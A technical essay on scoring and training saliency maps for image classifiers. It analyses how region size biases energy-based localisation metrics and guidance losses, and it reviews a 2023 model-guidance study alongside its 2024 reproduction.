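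The scores depend on the width chosen for the spot. The gaze study avoids this in a second correction, which takes the comparison points from where people looked on other images. The equivalent for saliency maps is to lay the maps of other images over the region and average the share of each map that falls inside. The test has already produced these maps. They also capture patterns produced by the network and the attribution method, such as bright borders, that a centre map would miss.

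A reference based on maps from other pictures would be particularly useful for guided models. Training on annotated regions could teach a network to produce maps that are bright wherever objects usually are. If we only subtracted $a$, this would count as better localisation. With the reference, the corrected score would be about zero, because maps from other pictures would score about as well as the picture's own map. But the reference can also remove real localisation. If every bird in the test set sits in the middle, a network that uses only the bird produces the same map each time, and the correction cannot distinguish it from a network that always highlights the middle. The reference also changes from model to model, so a study would need to report $q$ for both the guided model and the baseline.

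In their study of Alzheimer's disease, Böhle and colleagues used healthy people's scans as a reference. They divided the energy in each brain area by the average for healthy people and called the result the gain. They had aligned all scans to a standard brain, so each area was in the same place in every scan. The ten areas with the highest gain changed considerably with a setting of the attribution method, probably because some settings left almost no energy in healthy brains, which inflated the gain. $\mathrm{EPG}_q$ avoids this problem, since it becomes unstable only when $q$ is close to 1.

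Jaheen used two further controls for mammograms. One is a conspicuity map, which marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings and involves no classifier. The other is a map from the same networks after all their learned weights are replaced with random ones. An attribution method that does no better than the conspicuity map may be marking whatever stands out, whether or not the network uses it.

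All these corrections use EPG as input, so they are also sensitive to outliers. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected the energy share for this reason. On a ResNet-50, plain gradient maps scored best because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. The paper used the top-$k$ share instead. Its chance level is also $a$, so the same subtraction applies.

### Size bands and excluded pictures

Researchers can also compare only regions of similar size, which leaves the formula unchanged. Kohlbrenner and colleagues plotted average EPG against box size in 100 narrow bands, with the uniform map as a baseline. This is the most informative presentation because it requires no model of how stray energy behaves and shows at which sizes a method does better. They noted that all methods approach a perfect score once the box covers more than half of the picture. The uniform map does too, so close-ups are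 of little use for evaluating any method.

Size bands need many images. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had about 15,000 measurements on VOC. If EPG has a standard deviation of 0.23, as Sauter and colleagues found on COCO, the mean for each of three 33-image bands would have a standard error of 0.04. That could hide a moderate gain, although comparing two models image by image would reduce the noise. Wide bands correct only partly for size, because the chance level in a band from 0 to 25% still varies from almost nothing to 0.25. Bands also don't separate the effect of size from that of class.

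Excluding images that the object fills is easier but cruder. *Restricting the Flow* kept only ImageNet images whose box covered less than 33% of the image, and *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) adopted the same limit. This discards about three quarters of the validation set, leaving 11,849 of 50,000 images. Other studies set the limit at 25% or 50%, and their averages cannot be compared with these, even for the same method on the same network.

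### Mosaics of equal cells

The grid pointing game makes every region the same size. The researcher joins pictures of different classes into a mosaic of $n$ by $n$ equal cells and computes the classifier's map for one class. The score is the share of positive energy in the cell that contains that class. Despite its name, the metric is EPG with the cell as the region, and it needs no bounding boxes. A uniform map scores $1/n^2$ on every mosaic, and a map with all its positive energy in the correct cell scores 1.

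In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used two-by-two mosaics, for which the chance level is 0.25. They computed 2,000 maps for each attribution method, using only pictures that the network had classified with at least 0.99 confidence, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. This selection makes the test less realistic because it leaves out the difficult pictures on which shortcuts may matter most. The mosaics are also unlike anything in the training data.

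Evidence for a class can come from more than one cell even when the network classifies confidently. In one example, two breeds of dog in opposite corners shared low-level features, and the second dog raised the score for the first dog's breed. A correct map would highlight both dogs and lose points. DiFull, a stricter version, prevents this by processing each cell separately and giving each its own classification layer. No pixel in another cell can then affect the score, so any energy there must be an error of the attribution method. An intermediate version, DiPart, separates only the classification layers and lets some influence cross the borders between cells.

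The follow-up paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found similar trends on deeper networks, including a VGG19 and a ResNet-152. Equal-sized cells do not correct for differences in which layer each method explains. Both papers stress that methods must explain the same layer to be comparable, since the differences between some of them practically vanished once they did.

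A more serious limitation of the grid game is that it cannot detect the shortcut that guided training is supposed to remove. Each cell contains a whole photograph, including its background, so if a network recognises a waterbird by the water, all its energy still falls in the right cell and the score is perfect. DiFull is even less suitable for comparing a guided model with its baseline, because a faithful attribution method should score 1 on both, whatever each network uses within the cell. Both mosaics are still good tests of attribution methods.

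### Attention-IoU

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, designed a score that is meant to be independent of size and needs no threshold. They divide the map and the mask by their sums, which gives $\hat A$ and $\hat M$, and compute

$$\frac{\sum_{h,w} \hat A_{hw}\,\hat M_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} \left(\frac{\hat A_{hw} + \hat M_{hw}}{2}\right)^2}$$

Attention-IoU is 1 if map and mask are identical after the division, and 0 if they don't overlap. The proof of size invariance shows that the score stays the same when map and mask grow by the same factor. That holds for the part of a map that follows the object, but stray energy doesn't grow when the object does. A uniform map scores $4a/(1+3a)$, which is 0.04 on the region covering 1% and 0.88 on the one covering 64%. If the object's share spreads evenly over the region, a map with $s = 0.3$ scores 0.72 and 0.94 on the same two regions.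 Attention-IoU is therefore no more immune to the chance effect than EPG is, and its chance level on large regions is higher.

The score also penalises uneven maps. A map that highlights half of the region evenly, and nothing outside it, scores 0.80 whatever the region's size, while a map with one bright pixel scores close to zero. A model therefore cannot score well by highlighting a tiny spot, but a map that correctly highlights only a bird's beak is penalised too.

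Serianni and colleagues shrink the mask to the grid of the Grad-CAM map instead of enlarging the map, which helps with small regions. A region of 16 by 16 pixels inside one cell can then become a single non-zero cell, and a map with all its energy in that cell scores 1. EPG on the enlarged map could not exceed 0.25 for the same region. However, with the shrunken mask, the score no longer distinguishes the object from the rest of its cell.

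They validated the score on versions of Waterbirds in which the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%, with 20 networks per setting. Worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21 and the score for the bird mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The drops are 74% and 42%, although they describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional. The result is still useful evidence that the score reflects how much a network relies on the background, but it is not evidence of size invariance, because every network was tested on the same birds at the same sizes.

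On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Serianni and colleagues compared scores across 17 attributes whose masks range from hair to lips. The mask score did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy. Networks classifying "wearing lipstick" got a relatively low mask score, which they attribute to the networks using other features associated with gender. That may be right, but the lips also cover a small part of the picture, so their chance level is low. Subtracting each mask's chance level would help to separate the two explanations.

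### Use in studies from 2026

Recent studies have begun to report chance levels, though not consistently. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, gives the score a uniform map would get on its test of whether a map highlights the right moment of a clip. For location within each frame, it reports only energy pointing, the share of the map's energy that falls inside the box, on 300 clips with boxes of different sizes, so readers cannot compare the location scores with chance.

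Jaheen's audit of mammography classifiers goes further and scores every map against its own chance level. It covers 1,345 mammograms with cancer, three types of network and three attribution methods, and tests whether the maps are worse for dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a lesion. For the pointing game, the peak may lie up to 5 mm outside the lesion, and the chance level is the area of this enlarged target divided by the area of the breast. This accounts for the margin, which the original game did not. Dividing by the area of the whole image would count the black background, which would lower the chance level and make every method look better.

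Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. Chance does not explain the gap, because random peaks would have hit 1.2 percentage points more of the lesions in dense breasts. The energy lift was also 0.86 bits lower in dense breasts. But dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. Adjusting for lesion type, lesion area and several other factors shrank the estimated gap in energy lift to 0.15 bits, which was no longer statistically significant. The study uses a single collection of digitised films, so the figures may differ on modern equipment. Correcting for chance makes individual scores easier to interpret, but it does not make two groups of images comparable if their contents also differ.

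## Losses that train on regions, and how region size enters them

Region size affects training as well as scoring, because the explanation loss compares the saliency map with the same annotated region. But training depends only on the slope of the loss (how much it changes when the map changes), so a large region can give a picture a low loss without increasing its influence on the network.

Rao and colleagues compared four losses: L1, per-pixel cross-entropy, RRR* and Energy. All except Energy use a map rescaled to a peak of 1. Let $\hat A^+$ be the positive part of the map divided by its maximum, and $\hat A$ the signed map divided by its largest absolute value. The picture has $N = HW$ pixels, and the region contains $aN$ of them. The examples reuse the bird with $a = 0.05$ and the bus with $a = 0.6$, in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

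### L1 and the pressure to fill the region

The L1 loss is the average distance between the map and the mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h,w}\left|M_{hw} - \hat A^+_{hw}\right| = a\,(1-u) + (1-a)\,v$$

Here $u$ is the average of $\hat A^+$ inside the region and $v$ is the average outside it. The loss is zero only when every pixel inside is 1 and every pixel outside is 0.

A map with one bright pixel on the object and zeros elsewhere has $u \approx 0$ and $v = 0$, so its loss is about $a$, which is 0.05 for the bird and 0.60 for the bus. Moving the bright pixel to a shortcut in the background adds only $2/N$, or 0.00004. The bright pixel's location therefore has almost no effect on the L1 loss of a sparse map, which depends almost entirely on how much of the region is dark. When the region covers more than half of the picture, a uniform map has a lower loss than a sparse map with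 its bright pixel on the object (0.40 versus 0.60 for the bus).

The loss pushes each pixel inside the region up and each pixel outside it down, with the same strength at any region size. The total upward push is therefore proportional to $a$, so L1 mainly brightens the region in a close-up and mainly darkens the background when the object is small. Rescaling by the peak flattens the map further. If the region holds more energy than the background, excluding the peak, lowering the peak increases the sum of the rescaled values inside the region more than the sum outside, and the loss falls.

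This matches what Rao and colleagues saw in their maps. On a photograph of a cat, models trained with Energy or RRR* highlighted a fairly small part of the box, while those trained with L1 spread the highlight over much more of it. Such spreading is undesirable for a medical finding, because Faruqui and Dubey argue that a loss that requires the map to fill the box would teach the network to use healthy tissue as evidence.

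The formula also shows why L1 is sensitive to loose boxes. A box that is 50% too wide and 50% too high covers 2.25 times the correct area, so a map that exactly fills the correct box has an L1 loss of $1.25a$ instead of zero. The Energy loss on that map doesn't change. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, L1's results became clearly worse and Energy's stayed about the same.

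### Per-pixel cross-entropy and the missing background

Binary cross-entropy normally has one term for pixels that should be bright and another for pixels that should be dark. The version in the comparison keeps only the term for bright pixels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPCE}} = -\frac{1}{aN}\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,\log \hat A^+_{hw}$$

Dividing by $aN$ makes the loss an average over the region. If every pixel inside the region has a tenth of the map's peak value, the loss is 2.3 for both the bird and the bus. The loss is independent of size in this sense, but only because it leaves out the background. A uniform map therefore gets the lowest possible loss, zero, on every picture.

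A pixel outside the region can affect this loss only if it is the map's peak. Lowering a peak in the background raises all the rescaled values inside the region. The rest of the background can stay as bright as before, which may explain why Rao and colleagues saw only minor changes in the maps after training with this loss.

The logarithm also causes a practical problem, because it is infinite at zero and $\hat A^+$ is zero wherever the evidence is negative. Sauter and colleagues could not train with this loss because its value became "not a number". They do not identify the cause, but a logarithm of zero is a plausible one.

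### RRR* and the size of the background

RRR* adds up the squared values outside the region and ignores those inside:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR*}} = \sum_{h,w} (1 - M_{hw})\,\hat A_{hw}^2$$

RRR* generalises the loss of Ross and colleagues, who penalised the raw gradients of the log-probabilities, summed over all classes, so a network could lower the loss by shrinking its gradients everywhere. Rao and colleagues allow any attribution method and divide the map by its largest absolute value, so shrinking the whole map no longer lowers the loss. A network can still lower it by raising the map's peak inside the region. Doubling that peak halves every rescaled value outside and cuts the loss to a quarter. RRR* therefore rewards a single very bright pixel on the object, although its formula contains no term for attribution inside the region.

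RRR* is a sum, so it grows with the number of background pixels, $(1-a)N$. If each of these pixels has a tenth of the peak value, the loss is 477 for the bird and 201 for the bus. With the same guidance weight $\lambda$, the penalty for the bird's picture is therefore 2.4 times as large. These large sums explain why Rao and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.000005 and 0.00005 for RRR*, a hundred times smaller than for Energy.

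The RRR* loss depends on how many background pixels are bright, not on their share of the map's energy. Suppose one map of the bird picture has a value of 1 throughout the region and 0.1 in the background, while another has a value of 1 at 100 pixels on a caption in the corner and 0 everywhere else. RRR* is 477 for the first map and 100 for the second, so it is lower for the map that lies entirely on the shortcut. EPG gives the opposite ranking, with 0.34 for the first map and 0 for the second.

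RRR* squares signed values, so it also penalises background pixels that count against the class. The other three losses drop negative values. *Attri-Net* (2024), which presents a classifier whose explanations are part of its decision mechanism, uses the absolute values of the map in the Energy loss so that it penalises these pixels too.

### Energy and its two gradients

If $I$ is the positive energy inside the region and $O$ the positive energy outside, the Energy loss is

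$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{I}{I+O}$$

Differentiating EPG with respect to each amount gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{EPG}}{\partial I} = \frac{(I+O) - I}{(I+O)^2} = \frac{O}{(I+O)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{EPG}}{\partial O} = -\frac{I}{(I+O)^2}$$

Each positive pixel adds its own value to $I$ or $O$, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to the pixel as with respect to that sum. Gradient descent raises each positive pixel inside the region in proportion to $O/(I+O)^2$ and lowers each one outside in proportion to $I/(I+O)^2$. With 6 units of energy inside and 4 outside, these values are 0.04 and 0.06. With 1 unit inside and 9 outside, they are 0.09 and 0.01.

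The downward push is therefore weakest where it is most needed. When all the energy lies on a shortcut, $I$ is zero and the Energy loss does not push the shortcut's pixels down at all. It can only raise pixels inside the region. If those pixels all hold negative values, the step that sets negative values to zero also blocks their gradient. The Energy loss then has no effect on that picture until the classification loss, or guidance on other pictures, makes some value inside the region positive. L1 and RRR* still push the background down in this situation.

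The Energy loss can also fall while the background shortcut adds as much to the class score as before. For example, if training raises the energy inside the region from 1 unit to 9 and leaves 9 units on the background, EPG rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

The area fraction $a$ does not appear in the gradients, so region size matters only through its effect on $I$ and $O$. For a uniform map with total energy $T$, the upward push on a pixel inside the region is $(1-a)/T$ and the downward push on a pixel outside it is $a/T$. The upward push is therefore 19 times the downward push for the bird, but only two thirds of it for the bus.

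Whether large or small regions have more influence overall is less clear, because it depends on how a network's map changes during training. If the map starts uniform, brightening the whole region by 1% raises EPG by 0.0005 on the bird and by 0.0024 on the bus. But in the mixture model, a given rise in the share $s$ raises EPG more on the bird than on the bus.

The table compares the four losses on four simple maps. Where a cell has two values, they are for the bird and the bus.

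| Loss | One bright pixel inside | Region lit evenly | Whole picture lit evenly | One bright pixel outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.05 / 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.60 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | infinite | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| RRR* | 0 | 0 | 47,667 / 20,070 | 1 |
| Energy | −1 | −1 | −0.05 / −0.60 | 0 |

### Thresholds and area terms

Later papers have changed what the Energy loss penalises. Faruqui and Dubey rescale each Grad-CAM map, keep only values of at least 0.5 and penalise the share of the retained evidence that lies outside the boxes. Their earlier paper, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), similarly kept the top half of the map's values to suppress noise.

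The threshold stops the loss from penalising faint evidence. If the bird's region holds 1 everywhere and the background 0.49, the thresholded loss is zero, even though EPG is below 0.10. The smaller the region, the more energy can lie in the background without affecting the loss.

The plain Energy loss also allows a map to shrink to a few pixels. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, worked with a gate, a learned map with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell that sets how much the cell counts in the classification. Their Energy version adds a second penalty:

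$$\lambda_{\text{area}}\left(\bar G - 0.25\right)^2$$

where $\bar G$ is the gate's average over all cells and all pictures in a training batch. This discourages gates that are almost entirely closed. The target of 0.25 is the same whatever the size of the objects. Because the average covers the whole batch, a small opening for a bird can balance a large one for a bus, but a batch containing only small objects would still push the gate to open on the background.

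### Energy* changes the weight of each picture

Sauter and colleagues proposed Energy* to make training account for box size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy*}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EPG}}{(\text{area})^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The annotators' boxes fix the area, and nothing in the network can change it. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy*}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{area}}}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{EPG}$$

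This is the gradient of the ordinary Energy loss divided by a constant for each picture. The 1 at the front has no effect on training. Energy* therefore changes only how much each picture counts, not the best map for that picture or the direction in which guidance pushes the network on it.

The same holds for any correction that shifts or rescales EPG by an amount that depends only on the region. Subtracting the chance level $a$ does not change the gradient, so the high score of a uniform map on a large region does not train the network to keep the map uniform. Dividing by $1-a$, as the chance-corrected score does, would multiply the guidance by 1.05 on the bird and by 2.5 on the bus. This shifts weight towards large regions, whereas Energy* shifts it towards small ones, although both address the same problem in the score.

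The paper does not state the unit of area in the loss. Its plots and a poster by Sauter and colleagues give box size in pixels, which would make the divisor $224\sqrt a$. Sauter and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ for both losses, so Energy* had the following effective weights.

| Share of the picture | Pixels | Divisor | Effective $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 502 | 22 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 2,509 | 50 | 0.010 |
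| 25% | 12,544 | 112 | 0.0045 |
| 60% | 30,106 | 174 | 0.0029 |

Rao and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.0005 and 0.005 for the Energy loss on fully annotated data. The example command in their released code, *model-guidance* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023), uses 0.001. When only some images had boxes, they raised $\lambda$ to between 0.05 and 0.5 to keep the guidance term the same size relative to the classification loss.

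The comparison between Energy and Energy* was therefore very uneven. The Energy model trained with a weight 100 times the largest that Rao and colleagues used for full annotation. After the division, the Energy* model trained with roughly the usual weight on medium and large regions and a few times more on small ones.

### Why the reported result is ambiguous

Sauter and colleagues trained B-cos networks on VOC for 50 epochs with each loss, guiding the maps at the input layer. The Energy* model had a higher F1 and a lower EPG. They present the Energy* loss as a way to account for different box sizes, but greatly reducing $\lambda$ should also raise F1 and lower EPG. Localisation and F1 mostly traded off in both guidance studies, so weaker guidance should move a model back towards its baseline on both measures.

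Other experiments also show that a network's maps depend on the strength of guidance. Ross and colleagues made images of 5 by 5 pixels in which either of two rules gave the right class: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. An ordinary network learned the corner rule. When they penalised gradients on the corners and raised $\lambda$, the network moved gradually to the other rule, and over a wide range of settings it used both. Liang and colleagues found that the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and boxes, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.654 to 0.717 as they raised the weight of their gate loss from 0.25 to 2. Raising the weight to 4 brought no further gain.

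The result fits the assumption that area is measured in pixels. If area were a fraction of the picture, the divisor would be at most 1, and Energy* would strengthen guidance on every picture, doubling it for a box that covers a quarter. We would then expect a higher EPG, but the result was lower. This evidence is indirect, and Sauter and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so random variation could also have affected the outcome.

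Energy* may still have improved the maps of small objects despite the lower mean EPG, because a model could localise small objects better and large ones worse. The shift in weight also has some justification. Starting from uniform maps, brightening the whole region by a given percentage improves EPG five times as much on the bus as on the bird, and dividing by the square root of area reduces this ratio to about 1.5. But under the mixture model, small regions already have more influence with the ordinary Energy loss, and Energy* would increase that imbalance.

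### Experiments that could separate the two effects

The easiest test is to train with the ordinary Energy loss at $\lambda = 0.0045$, the effective weight of Energy* on a box that covers a quarter of the image. If this gives about the same F1 and EPG as Energy*, weaker guidance is enough to explain the result.

To test the effect of the reweighting alone, researchers would have to keep the average weight constant. They could divide each picture's factor $1/\sqrt{\text{area}}$ by the average factor over the training set, so that the weights average 1. If half of the regions had $a = 0.05$ and half had $a = 0.6$, the small regions would get a weight of 1.55 and the large ones 0.45. Both losses could then use the same $\lambda$. As a further control, researchers could shuffle these weights among the pictures, which would keep the same set of weights but remove the link between weight and region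 size.

Equal average weights don't guarantee equally strong guidance, because the gradient of EPG varies between pictures. A safer comparison would be to train models with each loss at several values of $\lambda$ and plot EPG against F1. If the points for Energy* lie on the same curve as those for Energy, the reweighting gives no better trade-off than changing $\lambda$.

The comparison also needs separate scores for small, medium and large regions. If the reweighting works as intended, EPG should be higher with Energy* than with an Energy run of matched strength on small regions, and probably somewhat lower on large ones. A similar change in all three size bands would suggest that the overall strength of guidance was responsible. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether the differences exceed the usual variation. Sauter and colleagues call for further experiments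 on $\lambda$ and for longer training.

Researchers can check the relative size of the two loss terms before starting a comparison. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) did this for a loss that penalises attribution outside the object, and found that the penalty was usually between 0.01 and 1 times the classification loss. This check would have immediately revealed the difference in strength in the comparison between Energy and Energy*.

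### Dice loss and balanced cross-entropy

Sauter and colleagues also suggest looking for a loss that does not depend on box size and name Dice loss, which comes from medical image segmentation, as a candidate. For a map $G$ with values between 0 and 1, the usual version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,G_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} G_{hw} + \sum_{h,w} M_{hw}} = 1 - \frac{2I}{I + O + aN}$$

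where $I$ and $O$ are now the sums of $G$ inside and outside the region. Dice loss is independent of size for maps with nothing outside the region. If such a map lights a tenth of the region at 1, the loss is 0.82 at any size, whereas L1 would be $0.9a$. A map that matches the region exactly has a loss of zero.

Dice loss depends on region size once the map has energy outside the region. A map that holds 1 everywhere has a loss of $(1-a)/(1+a)$, which is 0.90 on the bird and 0.25 on the bus. If the region is fully lit and the background holds 0.1, the loss is 0.49 on the bird and 0.03 on the bus. Dice loss is therefore not size-invariant for the maps that guided training is meant to correct.

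Dice loss shares the Energy loss's weakness that the gradient at a pixel outside the region, here $2I/(I+O+aN)^2$, is zero when no attribution falls inside the region. Dice loss also favours attribution that fills the region, so with bounding boxes it encourages the network to highlight background within the box, which the Energy loss does not do.

*Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (Bao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists Dice among the losses that are sensitive to size when one picture contains several objects. The paper studies networks that mark the most conspicuous objects in a picture, but the problem also arises in guided training, where the region is the union of all boxes for a class. Suppose a picture has one bicycle of 90 cells and another of 10. Dice loss is 0.05 for a map that fills only the large bicycle and 0.82 for a map that fills only the small one. The Energy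 loss is −1 for both maps, so it doesn't require the network to use both bicycles. The paper proposes computing the loss separately for each part of the picture and combining the results, which stops the large object from dominating.

A better candidate for size invariance is the balanced cross-entropy that Liang and colleagues used:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BBCE}} = -\tfrac12\Big(\underset{\text{inside}}{\text{mean}}\,\log G \;+\; \underset{\text{outside}}{\text{mean}}\,\log(1-G)\Big)$$

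The region and the background each supply half the total weight, whatever their areas. If a map has one uniform brightness inside the region and another outside it, its loss therefore doesn't depend on the region's size. With 1 inside and 0.1 outside, the loss is 0.05 on both the bird and the bus. The loss still penalises dark pixels in the region, so it too rewards maps that fill a box.

Very small regions cause a separate problem on a coarse grid. Liang and colleagues shrink the mask to the grid by taking the nearest pixel for each cell, so a box smaller than a cell can disappear. The loss then treats the whole image as background and pushes the map down everywhere, including on the object. Faruqui and Dubey also use a coarse grid but project the boxes onto it directly.

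Liang and colleagues applied energy, Dice and balanced cross-entropy objectives directly to class activation maps. They tested all three on CUB, a bird photograph dataset, and two of them on the chest X-ray datasets VinDr and RSNA. The table gives EPG, followed by a score for the overlap between the true box and a box drawn from the map.

| Objective | CUB | VinDr | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.788 / 0.584 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.189 / 0.200 |
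| Energy | 0.866 / 0.651 | 0.390 / 0.255 | 0.565 / 0.361 |
| Dice | 0.786 / 0.696 | not tested | not tested |
| Balanced cross-entropy | 0.837 / 0.769 | 0.402 / 0.361 | 0.568 / 0.420 |

The bird results are consistent with the formulas. The energy objective gave the highest EPG, while Dice and balanced cross-entropy, which both reward coverage, gave better overlap. Dice did not raise EPG. Balanced cross-entropy had the best overlap but lowered classification accuracy from 74.9% to 73.7%.

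On the X-rays, balanced cross-entropy matched the Energy loss even on EPG. The baseline maps had less than a fifth of their energy in the boxes, and at that level the Energy loss pushes the background down only weakly. Balanced cross-entropy penalises a bright background however little energy falls inside the boxes, which may explain the match, but the experiment did not isolate this effect because the two losses also differ in how they scale the map and how strongly they act on the network.

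## The 2023 guidance study and its 2024 reproduction, claim by claim

Rao and colleagues compared guidance methods in 2023 and drew ten conclusions, nine numbered R1 to R9 and one about Waterbirds. In 2024 Sauter and colleagues reran a small part of the experiments and judged most of the conclusions reproducible. They did not clearly separate claims that failed from claims they could not test, and they used largely the same code and the same main metric as the original study.

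### The original design

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks as plain classifiers for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on VOC and 60 on COCO. They tried three learning rates and used the checkpoint with the best validation F1 as the baseline. They then trained each baseline with the explanation term for another 50 epochs on VOC or 10 on COCO.

The main experiments used three versions of the ResNet-50: an ordinary one, an X-DNN (a modified network that gives exact Integrated Gradients in one backward pass) and a B-cos network. The ordinary network had two attribution methods, input times gradient and Grad-CAM, and the others had one each, which makes four combinations of network and method. The study guided the attribution maps at five depths, from the input to the last convolutional layer, with four losses and three guidance weights per loss. On two datasets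 this gives 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 480 guided models, the total Sauter and colleagues count. The three networks, three learning rates and two datasets give 18 baselines.

A guided model can gain EPG and lose F1, so no single metric determines which model is best. Rao and colleagues therefore evaluated every checkpoint on the validation images and kept each one that no other checkpoint beat on F1, EPG and IoU together. For example, if two checkpoints have the same IoU, but one has an F1 of 80 and an EPG of 60 and the other has an F1 of 78 and an EPG of 70, both are kept. They then evaluated the kept checkpoints, known as the Pareto front, on the test images. Training for 50 epochs with each of three weights produced up to 150 checkpoints per configuration on VOC.

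A front is more informative than one hand-picked model because it shows the whole trade-off. But it makes small gains over the baseline hard to interpret, because the baseline is a single checkpoint chosen for F1 alone. The plots also show the baseline before the second round of training. It would have been fairer to train the baseline for the same extra epochs with $\lambda = 0$, so that only the explanation term differed. This matters little for an EPG gain of 20 points but a lot for an F1 gain of one point.

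The example maps in the paper come from the strongly guided end of the front, because Rao and colleagues chose the model with the highest EPG among those that had lost at most 5 points of F1. A user who cared more about accuracy would choose a model with less tidy maps.

### What the rerun covered

Sauter and colleagues trained 18 of the 480 guided models and 3 of the 18 baselines. For the main comparison they used only COCO, which they considered the more diverse and demanding dataset. The 18 guided models cover every combination of three networks, two layers (input and last) and three losses, with one guidance weight each. Where the original study listed several values without naming the best, they used the middle one. They ran every experiment once, which took 74.75 hours in total on an A100 graphics processor, and they describe the results as indicative, not conclusive.

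The released code lacked the IoU thresholds and the held-out images used to choose them, which further reduced what the reproduction could cover. Training with per-pixel cross-entropy took only a single command but failed numerically, so the comparison omits that loss. Sauter and colleagues asked the original team for help, but the reply came late and answered only some of their questions.

Sauter and colleagues used the released code for VOC and COCO, so any error in that code would affect both studies. Waterbirds is a partial exception because Rao and colleagues, in the notes to their code, only promised to release its scripts later. Sauter and colleagues had to write their own from the description in the paper, so agreement on Waterbirds is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement on COCO.

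Because the rerun uses COCO, it also has no numbers that can be compared directly with the best-known ones in the original, which come from VOC. Sauter and colleagues present their COCO results as plots and compare trends. The table gives their verdict on each claim and a more exact description of what they established.

| Claim | Content | Verdict in the 2024 paper | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Energy gives the best trade-off between EPG and F1 | Yes | Confirmed against two of the three rival losses |
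| R2 | L1 gives the best trade-off between IoU and F1 | No | Not tested |
| R3 | Energy concentrates on the object within the box | Yes | Confirmed against L1 |
| R4 | B-cos networks localise best at the input layer | Yes | Confirmed |
| R5 | Every network improves when guided at the last layer | Partially | Confirmed for Energy and L1, not for RRR* |
| R6 | Guidance can raise F1 as well as localisation | Partially | Confirmed, but for a different network |
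| R7 | A small share of annotated pictures is enough | Yes | Confirmed with about 739 pictures, not with 25 |
| R8 | Energy tolerates boxes that are too large | Yes | Confirmed |
| R9 | Guiding a deeper layer is faster and nearly as good | Not attempted | Not tested |
| Waterbirds | Boxes on 1% of pictures improve generalisation | Yes | Confirmed for Energy, mixed for L1 |

The "No" for R2 is misleading. Sauter and colleagues attach the note "Issue with IoU" and explain elsewhere that they left out all results that depend on this metric. They also write that they could test eight of the ten claims, which is correct only if R2 and R9 both count as untested. Their appendix does plot IoU against F1 on COCO for several losses, networks and layers, but they don't state the threshold used for the plot or use it to judge R2.

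R2 could have been tested without the original thresholds. A new team could have set aside some of COCO's validation images and used them to choose a threshold. This threshold would have differed slightly from the original, but R2 concerns how the losses rank, and the same threshold would have applied to every loss.

### Each loss scores best on the metric it resembles

In the original study, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 for all three networks, at both the input and the last layer, on both datasets. The result also held for B-cos versions of two other architectures, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer, and when mean average precision replaced F1. In the reproduction, Energy again gave the highest EPG for all three networks at both layers and beat the baseline every time.

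This is R1, and it is close to true by construction. The Energy loss is the negative of EPG, so R1 uses EPG to compare a model trained to raise EPG with models trained to do something else. R2 has a similar problem, because a map that equals the box exactly has an L1 loss of zero and an IoU of 1 at any threshold up to the map's maximum. Rao and colleagues found that L1 gave the best IoU with few exceptions, and concluded that either loss could be the right choice, depending on the use.

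R1 has some empirical content. The scores come from test images, so the networks had learned to produce well-placed maps for images whose boxes they had never seen. This could not have been predicted from the formulas, and nor could the drop in F1, which was small at first for the B-cos network. But neither finding shows that the network's decisions have changed in the way the maps suggest. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* raises the general concern that training towards boxes and masks may improve how the explanations look without changing how the network decides.

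R3 uses SegEPG, the outline-based score, which no loss had optimised. Rao and colleagues found that Energy scored higher than L1 on SegEPG for every network and layer, and Sauter and colleagues found the same trend. Neither loss used the outlines, so this result is less circular than R1.

However, L1 is at a disadvantage on SegEPG because it rewards a map that fills the box evenly, background included, whereas Energy can leave the map concentrated on the object if it already was. R3 therefore shows that Energy avoids a side effect of L1. To show that guidance moves a map from nearby background onto the object, the guided models would have to beat the baseline on SegEPG. Rao and colleagues plot the baseline but discuss only the difference between the two losses.

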